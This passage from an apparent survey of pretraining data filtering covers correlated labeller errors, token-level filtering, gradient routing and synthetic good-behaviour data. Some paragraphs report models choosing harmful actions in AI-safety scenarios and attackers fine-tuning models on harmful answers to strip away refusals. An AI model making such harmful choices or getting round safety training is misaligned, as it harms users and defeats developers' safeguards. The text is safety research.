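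*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) replaced the observers with short programs called labelling functions. To find sentences saying that a gene causes a disease, one program might look up the pair in a database and another might search for a telling phrase. Each program votes or abstains. The method estimates the programs' accuracies from their votes, converts the votes on each sentence into a probability, and trains a classifier on those probabilities. On three tasks of this kind, it raised F1 by an average of 2.34 points over the older practice of using the vote of the first program that did not abstain. Ratner and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, extra unlabelled text improves the classifier at the same rate as extra hand-labelled text.

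With three labellers, the estimate takes only a few lines of algebra. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this algebra to make data programming much faster. Let y be the true label of a text, +1 for unwanted and −1 for acceptable, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the labellers' votes. Let a₁ be the average of v₁ × y. This product is +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong, so if the first labeller is 90% accurate, a₁ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

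Developers cannot calculate a₁ directly, because they don't know y. They can calculate E₁₂, the average of v₁ × v₂, which measures how often two labellers agree. Since y × y is always 1,

v₁ × v₂ = (v₁ × y) × (v₂ × y)

If the labellers' errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E₁₂ = a₁ × a₂, E₁₃ = a₁ × a₃, E₂₃ = a₂ × a₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a₁ squared, so

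a₁ = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ ÷ E₂₃)

Three labellers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have a values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The agreement is 0.48 between the first and second labellers, 0.32 between the first and third, and 0.24 between the second and third. For the first labeller, the formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8, which is correct. The same calculation recovers 0.6 and 0.4 for the others. The negative square roots would fit equally well, so developers also have to assume that the labellers are better than guessing.

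A majority vote of these three labellers would be right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than the best one alone. The larger benefit is knowing which labels to trust. All three agree on 51% of texts, and there they are right 98.8% of the time. On the rest, the majority is right only 81% of the time. When the best labeller disagrees with the other two, it is right about half the time.

The algebra also assumes that each labeller is equally accurate on both classes, a poor assumption when unwanted text is rare. Three labellers that pass everything always agree, so the formula rates them as perfect. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) avoids this by using covariances, which remove agreement due only to how often each labeller flags text. It ranks labellers by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on the two classes. A labeller that passes everything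 has zero covariance with the others, so it is rated no better than chance.

### When labellers share a teacher

Suppose that labellers 1 and 2 are copies of each other with 80% accuracy, and labeller 3 is independent with 70%. The copies always agree, so E₁₂ is 1, while E₁₃ and E₂₃ are both 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For each copy, the formula gives √(1 × 0.24 ÷ 0.24) = 1, or 100% accuracy instead of the true 80%. For the independent labeller, it gives √(0.24 × 0.24 ÷ 1) = 0.24 instead of 0.4, or 62% accuracy instead of 70%.

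A vote weighted by these estimates would always follow the copies. That does not make the labels worse here, because the copies are more accurate than labeller 3. But the method would treat every label as certain when a fifth of them are wrong. With the right accuracies, it would give the copies' label a 90% chance of being correct when labeller 3 agrees and 63% when it doesn't.

The damage can be much greater. In *Snorkel*, Ratner and colleagues describe ten labelling functions, of which five are copies of one another that guess at random and five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the others 50% accurate.

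Corpus labellers are seldom exact copies of one another, but sharing a teacher has a similar effect. Suppose a teacher is right 80% of the time, and three labellers each reproduce its labels 95% of the time, making their copying errors independently. Each labeller's true accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%. The formula gives 95% because it measures how well the labellers copy the teacher, and the votes alone cannot distinguish the teacher's label from the true one. Adding more labellers with the same teacher would not expose the problem, since every pair would still agree as often as the formula predicts.

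Labellers with different teachers can still share components and make similar errors. *JABER* (2026) notes that language models used to filter or annotate data may make more similar errors if they share a model family, training data, prompts or criteria. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, three small labellers, one for FineWeb-Edu and two for the later Nemotron-CC corpus, all use the same embedding model and process at most 512 tokens. If that model represents sarcasm and sincerity in the same way, combining the three labellers' votes will not distinguish sarcastic text from sincere text.

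Some methods try to correct for shared errors. Snorkel searches for pairs of labelling functions whose votes are correlated and models the correlation, so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice. Using Snorkel, Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 functions written by participants in a user study and got an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's own set. *CARE* (2026) instead models factors that influence all the labellers at once, such as how long or formal an answer is. But developers can't tell a factor common to every labeller from the truth unless they assume something about its form or have some true labels.

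### How often language models make the same mistakes

In the largest measurement, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, and so, in general, did more accurate models. A developer who picks the two best available teachers may therefore get two that mislabel the same pages.

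Some of this similarity probably comes from the questions. Many models choose the same wrong option when it looks plausible, and if the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. Neither explanation should much reassure someone labelling a corpus, because a web page can mislead every labeller in the same way.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

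effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the majority label of 100 people was treated as correct. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%.

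People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" are just minority opinions. But the result was similar when the nine judges chose the better of two answers, a task closer to preference labelling. They were worth 2.0 votes, and the panel's 92.7% accuracy was below the best judge's 95.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in multiple-choice legal questions. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

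Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what such a difference is worth. If two labellers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the unwanted text, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

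share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

Suppose each labeller misses 10% of the 10 billion unwanted tokens in the trillion-token example:

| Correlation between misses | Unwanted tokens missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10 billion |
| 0.26 | 0.33 billion |
| 0.36 | 0.42 billion |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 billion |

The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. The accuracy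 of the individual models mattered more than whether they were related.

Shared errors are more common on some tasks than on others. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's panel, with a correlation of 0.60, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between their results on 62 other tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a whole panel agreed on a wrong answer in only six of 198 science problems. Two of the six were not genuine shared errors, and the other four came from conventions or assumptions the models shared. Agreement may be good evidence when a problem has a definite answer that models can calculate. Deciding whether people would want a model to write a particular page is a different kind of problem, for which Kohli's results are probably the better guide.

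### The Nemotron-CC ensemble

Builders of large corpora tend to combine labellers more simply, without estimating each one's accuracy. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens that NVIDIA built with three quality labellers. Two use the same embedding model and were trained on the same 460,000 pages, but one was trained on labels from Mixtral 8x22B and the other on labels from Nemotron-4 340B. The third is a fastText classifier from another open corpus, DCLM. Its examples of good text were instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

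Each labeller ranks all the pages and divides them into 20 groups of equal size, numbered from 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three group numbers, so one enthusiastic labeller is enough. To test the method, Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, with the web text selected by different labellers:

| Labeller | Share of tokens rated high quality | Average score on ten tests |
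|---|---|---|
| Mixtral as teacher | 9% | 58.1 |
| Nemotron as teacher | 14% | 58.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4 |
| All three combined | 25% | 59.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu (not in the ensemble) | 8% | 59.0 |

The combination found about twice as much high-quality text as any single labeller, and the model trained on it did slightly better. The extra text is the more convincing gain, since the 0.4-point difference from FineWeb-Edu could easily be chance. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from having different labellers. A single labeller with a lower threshold could also select 25% of the tokens, but Su and colleagues did not report that comparison. They say they had time to try only one way of combining the scores.

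When labellers disagree, taking the highest score makes a filter that scores quality more lenient and one that scores harm stricter. If three quality labellers each overrate 10% of poor pages and their errors are independent, the highest score admits 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the poor pages, whereas three copies of the same labeller would admit only 10%. Maini and colleagues also took the higher of two scores, but theirs measured harm, so an unsafe page got through only if both labellers missed it. If each labeller independently missed 10% of unsafe pages, only 1% would get through.

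### Choosing a second labeller

One way to get a labeller that adds new information is to train it on different labels. Su and colleagues compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM labellers rated as high quality in one web crawl, and only 10% of the pages chosen by either were chosen by both. The two labellers have different standards, since FineWeb-Edu looks for educational value and DCLM looks for text that resembles answers and explanations. That difference may be an advantage in a quality filter. But two preference labellers with different standards would disagree even if neither made a mistake, so their disagreement doesn't show that their errors are independent.

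Labellers can also use different inputs. One that processes whole pages covers the text that a 512-token labeller cuts off, and one that uses the web address has information that the text may not contain. Hand-written rules don't inherit a teacher model's misjudgements, but they make plenty of mistakes of their own. Su and colleagues found that a conventional set of filters, mostly hand-written rules, removed 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu labeller rated as high quality. Exempting those tokens from the filters raised a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 54.1 to 57.5 and hardly changed its average on the other tests.

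A second labeller that is much less accurate than the first can still be a better choice than an equally accurate one if its misses are independent of the first's. Suppose the first labeller misses 10% of unwanted text. If the second also misses 10%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, neither flags 4.2% of the unwanted text. With an independent second labeller that misses 30%, that share falls to 3%. Independence helps little when the second labeller misses almost everything. The profanity list that Maini and colleagues tested missed 91% of the seriously unsafe pages, so even if its misses were independent of the first labeller's, the pair would still let 9.1% through.

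## Experiments on label errors in pretraining and methods that tolerate them

Even several labellers together let some unwanted text through, so developers need to know how much a model learns from it. Rathi and Radford measured this most directly, by adding errors to their labels and training new models at each error rate. Other researchers accept that some unwanted text will get through and try to reduce its effect on the model.

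### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford wanted models that know as little medicine as possible but still know related subjects such as biology. Their definition of medicine covers knowledge useful in a clinic, including symptoms, treatments and virology, and leaves out public health, psychiatry and childcare. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, giving the larger models proportionally more text.

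They compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, of which 600 passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". They trained the small labeller on these labels.

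Rathi and Radford filtered the flagged tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still processes a flagged token as context for later ones but does not learn to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the medical word.

They measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown in training. The slowdown is tenfold if a filtered model predicts medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute. For the largest models, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, while removing documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

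The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it probably depends on extending a trend line beyond the models tested. When text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. But other tests also show a large effect. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, one token-filtered model answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models trained on filtered data scored close to chance, while their scores in subjects far from medicine did not fall.

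Filtering tokens worked much better than filtering documents because of how medical text is distributed, not because the token labels were more accurate. The document labeller had the higher F1 score, 0.94 compared with 0.89, although each score measures agreement with a different set of labels. The document labeller flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical, so half of the tokens it discarded were not medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so about 70% of the documents it kept still contained at least one.

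A model can learn a surprising amount from fragments like these. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

### What random errors did

The token labeller disagreed with the labels from the sparse autoencoder on about 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford then flipped a share r of its labels at random, in both directions, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the result. A flip spoils a right label but corrects a wrong one, so the total error rate is

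0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

Small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective when the rate was low, but made little difference when it was already high. One likely reason is that a model's knowledge of a subject depends on the proportion by which its training text on that subject grows. If the error rate is the same for medical and other tokens, flipping 10% of labels lets in 71% more medical text than flipping none, while going from 40% to 50% lets in only 18% more. Developers may therefore gain more from improving a good labeller by a few points than from improving a poor one by the same amount.

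These flips were random, so they spread the missed tokens evenly over medicine. Rathi and Radford did not test errors concentrated in one subject, such as dermatology. Their main measure in these experiments, average loss on medical text, would not show whether a model had learned that subject well.

They also compared real classifiers, which make natural errors. They filtered the corpus with each of six token labellers, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and set each threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate labellers generally made better filters. Some of the labellers' errors were presumably systematic, but the comparison does not separate the effect of those errors from that of the random ones.

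### A stricter threshold

Rathi and Radford argue that developers can filter a corpus well even with an inaccurate classifier. Developers would lower the classifier's threshold until it missed almost no medical text, then train a large enough model on the remaining text. The filter would also remove a lot of acceptable text, but some would remain, and larger models can learn a subject from fewer examples.

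They tested this by varying the share of tokens filtered out, again on models with up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, those trained with stricter thresholds came closer to the ideal of knowing little about medicine and a lot about everything else. However, a stricter threshold also reduced general ability at any given model size, which a developer short of good text might not accept.

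The experiment is better evidence for the general idea than for the claim about poor labellers, because Rathi and Radford used their best labeller at every threshold. A lower threshold could not have corrected the random flips, because they were applied after the scores had been converted to labels.

### Storing unwanted knowledge where developers can delete it

A model trained on filtered text still learns from any text the filter missed, and stores what it learns among everything else. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried to control where a model stores such knowledge. After the model processes a passage, the training program calculates how to change each parameter to make that passage more probable. The gradient is the list of these changes. Gradient routing sets some of them to zero, so that a given passage can change only certain parameters.

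Their method for removing knowledge has three steps. Developers first add extra neurons to some of the model's layers. During training, they block or reverse the changes that text labelled as unwanted would make to the original neurons in those layers, so the extra neurons learn most of what that text teaches. They then delete the extra neurons and train the model briefly on acceptable text to repair the damage.

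Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. The "unwanted" stories, a fifth of the total, were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering did. When all of them had labels, filtering best withstood retraining on them.

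Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few parameters in every layer from the start. In their first experiment, these were one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units, which process that information. The method treats text in three ways, depending on its label:

| Text | Reserved parameters while the model processes it | Parameters it can change |
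|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as unwanted | On | Reserved ones only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | On | All |
| Confidently labelled as acceptable | Off | All except the reserved ones |

The last row prepares the model to lose its reserved parameters by making it predict some acceptable text without them. After training, the developers set those parameters to zero, which deletes whatever they contained.

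Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left part of the Spanish text unlabelled, as if a labeller had missed it. When 20% was unlabelled, this came to 144 million tokens. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million leakage, which here was about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from all the missed text without restriction.

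Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when as much as 40% of the Spanish text had no label.

The true leakage figures may be somewhat higher. A model can score very badly on Spanish just because it gives all Spanish words extremely low probabilities, even if it has learned how they fit together. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not when they measured leakage.

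### Why missed text drifts into the reserved part

Unlabelled text can change any parameter, so the model could learn from Spanish passages that were not labelled without storing what it learns in the reserved parameters. Cloud and colleagues use the term absorption to explain why this learning still tends to happen in the reserved parameters. Training on the labelled Spanish first stores some knowledge of Spanish there. When the model then processes an unlabelled Spanish passage, the reserved parameters are on and already help to predict it. This leaves less error to correct, so training on the passage has less effect on the other parameters.

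Results from a competing method support this explanation. That method also put unwanted knowledge in separate modules, but unlabelled stories never passed through them. Deleting the modules removed the unwanted knowledge only when every unwanted story had a label.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a trained model, with all masking turned off. As expected, Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did, relative to the parameters' size. But the other parameters changed by similar amounts for both languages. They suggest that the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size, but did not test this.

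Absorption can extend to unlabelled text that is related to the labelled text. Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of a model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Even so, absorption probably works best when the missed text resembles the labelled text, as one Spanish story resembles another. It may work less well for a kind of text that the classifier always misses. If the classifier never labels threats worded as friendly advice, for example, the model may process them with the same parameters it uses for real advice, and deleting the reserved parameters would not remove what it learned from them.

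Shilov and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Wikipedia. They trained a model with 254 million parameters and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Each article got a single topic, so many articles without the biology label still contained some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model could have done as well on that subject with 95% less compute.

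| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties for general knowledge because the compute freed by filtering was used to train them on more general text. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter did. This experiment is better evidence for practical use than the Spanish experiment because its labelling errors came from a real classifier.

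With this method, wrongly flagged text trains only the reserved parameters, so when the developers delete those parameters, they also remove what the model learned from that text.

### Costs and objections

The penalty for general knowledge is 5% in the analysis behind this table and 6% elsewhere in the same paper. The Spanish experiment suggests a larger penalty. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

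The original form of gradient routing did much worse. In *gradient routing masking gradients to localize computation*, a LessWrong discussion, one of the method's developers concedes that it "hurts performance a lot" in the children's-story experiment and suggests masking parameters directly to fix this, which Shilov and colleagues later did. When they ran the original form on Wikipedia for comparison, the finished model was only about as good as a filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

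Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, argues that training doesn't push a model to store dangerous knowledge twice, because the model can always use the copy in the reserved parameters. A commenter called this the crux of the argument and objected that gradients flow back through the reserved parameters. The objection is reasonable, since a missed passage can still change the parameters that feed into the reserved ones. The low leakage in the Spanish experiment suggests that such changes taught the rest of the model little Spanish, at least in very small models.

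Another forum commenter, Jack Sanderson, doubts that routing is better overall. He points out that it reduced the model's retained abilities, that the test used a very small model, and that routing with incomplete labels seemed to perform much worse than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering. He expects filtering to perform better as labels approach completeness. He thinks routing's main advantage is practical, because developers can use it in many cases where they could not label the data well enough to filter it.

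One of Sanderson's concerns was the lack of evidence that routed models resist relearning, and Shilov and colleagues provide some. Their routed Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match an unfiltered model, the same number as a strictly filtered model. A weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model whose biology knowledge was erased after training by a common method needed only 13 million. However, the routed model relearned quickly at first, so some of its biology knowledge may have been removed only superficially.

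Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than leading ones and that biology probably made up a larger share of their data than dangerous text would in a real corpus. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can do anything dangerous, and they expect that a user can get around the method by putting the missing information in the prompt. Cloud and colleagues say that results depend heavily on which text developers route, where they route it and how strongly they mask the gradients.

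Later work used larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a related method whose advantages grew as models increased from 48 million to 2 billion parameters. Anthropic has developed another, called GRAM, which approximates several differently filtered models in a single training run. A vetted laboratory could then get a version with knowledge of advanced virology, while everyone else gets a version without it.

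### Does missed text matter more in larger models?

Research in 2025 on deliberately corrupted data found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Shilov and colleagues conclude that filtering data for larger models requires more accurate labellers. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a labeller with the same recall misses more bad documents. In the trillion-token example, a recall of 90% leaves a billion unwanted tokens. With ten trillion tokens, recall would have to reach 99% to leave the same number.

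Rathi and Radford's filters became more effective as models and training data grew. This result and the seemingly opposite one above can both hold because they measure different things. A slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, so the filtered model can fall further behind while still getting better at medicine.

A simple model shows how. Suppose the loss on medical text falls in proportion to C^(−a) for unfiltered models and C^(−b) for filtered ones, where C is training compute and b is smaller than a. Finding the compute at which the two losses match gives

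slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. Rathi and Radford found that medical loss improved more slowly with compute in the filtered models. But it still fell, so a larger filtered model knows more medicine than a smaller one. A developer who worries about a fixed level of dangerous ability should therefore look at the filtered model's absolute performance as well as the slowdown.

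The content of the missed text probably matters too. A few hundred documents might be enough to teach one specific behaviour, especially if someone wrote them for that purpose. Competence in medicine, however, depends on facts and methods spread over a huge number of passages, and a small random sample would leave out most of them. Missed text would therefore be most dangerous when it repeatedly teaches one thing, as text from a classifier's blind spot might.

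Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a few documents it finds with a search tool. Researchers could test this by training two series of models of increasing size, one with a fixed number of missed documents and the other with missed documents as a fixed share of the corpus. They would also need to compare random misses with misses that are all of one kind.

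### Adding good examples

Developers may not have to find all the unwanted text if they can outweigh it with other text. Tice and colleagues lowered a model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 31% with a blocklist, but got a much larger effect by adding text. They had language models write millions of documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and makes the acceptable choice, often after considering the harmful one. These documents made up about 1% of the training data, and the rest was unfiltered. They also trained a model with a similar number of added documents in which the AI makes the harmful choice.

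They based the added documents on one set of test questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, and kept a second set separate. The models chose the harmful action at these rates:

| Training data | Questions used for the added documents | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with added examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
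| Unfiltered, with added examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Given the results in the second column, the model probably did not just memorise the right answers, although both sets of questions come from writing about AI safety and may resemble each other. Combining the filter with the good examples worked about as well as using the good examples alone.

Adding bad examples gives a rough idea of what more missed text would do. About five billion extra tokens of bad behaviour raised the rate by only six points on the first set and not at all on the second. This fits the medical experiment, where each further error did less harm once there were already many. The result is little help in estimating how much harm the first missed documents would do in an otherwise clean corpus.

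The benefit largely persisted after later training. After all the models had learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with good examples scored four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability, while versions that got the good examples only near the end of pretraining scored two points lower.

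Adding good examples late in pretraining can also work. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after the later stages of training, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout. Removing knowledge seems to require an earlier start. When Rathi and Radford began filtering out medical content 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective.

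Tice and colleagues tested their models on questions with two written choices, which is very different from acting over many steps with real tools, and they trained only one model for each kind of data. Their method changes what a model is inclined to do, so there is no reason to expect it to remove dangerous knowledge. It relies less on a labeller but still depends on machine judgement, because language models wrote the good examples.

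### Teaching the model to check its own text

*Beyond Safe Data* inserts a verdict after each passage, and these verdicts also helped outside the paper's invented world of drugs. The main experiment trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, split into passages of about 100 words. Later training kept the same format so that the finished model would judge both the user's request and its own answer as it wrote.

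The comparison most relevant to pretraining involves a model that got the verdicts only in later training. When the models judged whether answers were safe, the results were as follows:

| Verdicts introduced | Recall on unsafe answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| In later training only | 80.4% | 97.8% |
| In pretraining and later training | 91.2% | 94.9% |

Pretraining with verdicts reduced the share of unsafe answers that the model missed from 19.6% to 8.8%, but slightly lowered precision. Models pretrained with verdicts did better at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, though models pretrained without them improved quickly with size. For very large models, including verdicts only in the last part of pretraining might be enough.

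The method also helped when attackers trained the model further on harmful answers. The model then complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for both an ordinary model and the one that Maini and colleagues trained on filtered and rewritten text. This result depends on the developer controlling the training service, mixing a few safety examples into the attacker's data and starting each answer with the marker for a verdict. Without those measures, the model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests, so the method offers little protection once anyone can download the model.

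Random errors in the verdicts may do less harm than random errors in a filter, because the model can learn the majority verdict for each kind of text, as a classifier does. This would not hold for consistent errors. It also remains a prediction, because *Beyond Safe Data* did not vary the error rate of its classifier.

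## Systematic errors of corpus classifiers and their traces in trained models

Researchers have found several predictable patterns in classifiers' mistakes by altering a page and scoring it again, or by comparing what a filter keeps with what it removes. Showing that a pattern has affected a trained model is harder, because it requires training the model and then separating the effect of the wrong labels from the other effects of filtering.

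### What a quality labeller rewards

Many quality labellers learn to tell two collections apart, a small set of good examples and a random sample of web pages. Developers keep the pages with the highest scores, assuming that these are the ones most like the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is not quite what happens. Let h(x) be the chance that a random good example is x, and p(x) the chance that a random web page is x. If the labeller trains on equal numbers from both collections and learns as well as possible, its score is

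score(x) = h(x) ÷ (h(x) + p(x))

The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio of h(x) to p(x). A kind of text can rank highly because it is common among the good examples, or because it is rare on the web. These invented figures show the difference:

| Kind of text | Share of good examples | Share of the web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answers to questions | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.95 |
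| Explanatory articles | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 20% | 69% | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Articles outnumber worked answers three to one among the good examples, but the classifier ranks worked answers higher. A filter that keeps the top 4% of this web preserves that ratio, but one that keeps the top 1% gets only answers.

Nait Saada and colleagues found much the same thing when they trained 350-million-parameter models on web pages selected with various sets of good examples, then measured how well each model predicted those examples. For most sets, the loss fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for which the loss kept falling. With OpenOrca (questions with machine-written answers) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-heavy web text), strict filtering could produce a model that predicted the good examples worse than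 one trained on unfiltered pages.

To find the cause, researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, the models became steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The classifier had, in effect, dropped those of its own good examples that resembled ordinary web pages.

A labeller of this type will use any difference between its two collections, including irrelevant ones. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the labeller trained on them became biased toward short pages. Choosing OpenOrca documents by length did not remove the bias, which disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues also matched the lengths of the ordinary pages. The labeller trained on KnowledgePile had no such bias, so the error came from using OpenOrca as the source of examples. A developer who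 used OpenOrca without checking page lengths would probably never have noticed it.

The same problem makes it hard to interpret labellers that work across languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a labeller on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a labeller trained on French, where 1 would mean the same order. The good examples in every language came from similar sources, such as chat data and encyclopaedia text, so the agreement could reflect either shared formatting or features that good writing has in common across languages. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell which the labeller detects.

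### Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia

The FineWeb-Edu labeller learned from a teacher's scores, not from two collections, so the ratio formula does not apply to it directly. It has a preference for a particular style all the same. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. A large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrote each page like a Wikipedia article, with instructions to change the presentation and keep the information. Three labellers then scored both versions:

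| Labeller | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral as teacher | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron as teacher | 1.18 | 1.59 |

At the usual cutoff of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages, depending on the labeller, failed in their original form but passed after rewriting. That is a large share compared with the roughly 7.5% of random pages that the FineWeb-Edu labeller keeps. If few pages went from passing to failing, restyling the whole web would nearly double the number of pages it keeps.

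The rewriting may have changed more than style. Reorganising a muddled page under clear headings makes it easier to learn from, and the rubric is about suitability for teaching, so some of the increase may be justified. The test shows that the labellers respond to presentation, but not how much of that response is a mistake.

A second test applied only the FineWeb-Edu labeller to 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in all 26. Science pages scored among the highest before rewriting, and pages in some other subjects rarely reached the cutoff. These differences between subjects are less clearly an error, since a rubric based on school teaching should give some subjects higher scores.

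The preference may come partly from the teacher, since a later version of Llama scored pages 0.77 points higher than human annotators did. However, the 100 pages in that comparison came from those whose scores had changed most when rewritten, where style and content are most likely to conflict. The sample also gave equal weight to each teacher score from 0 to 5, although very few web pages earn a 4 or 5, and human raters can only match or lower a 5. Both choices probably make the gap larger than it would be on random pages. The comparison is good evidence that the teacher can be too generous, but it isn't a reliable measure of how generous the teacher usually is.

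### Dialect and the names of groups

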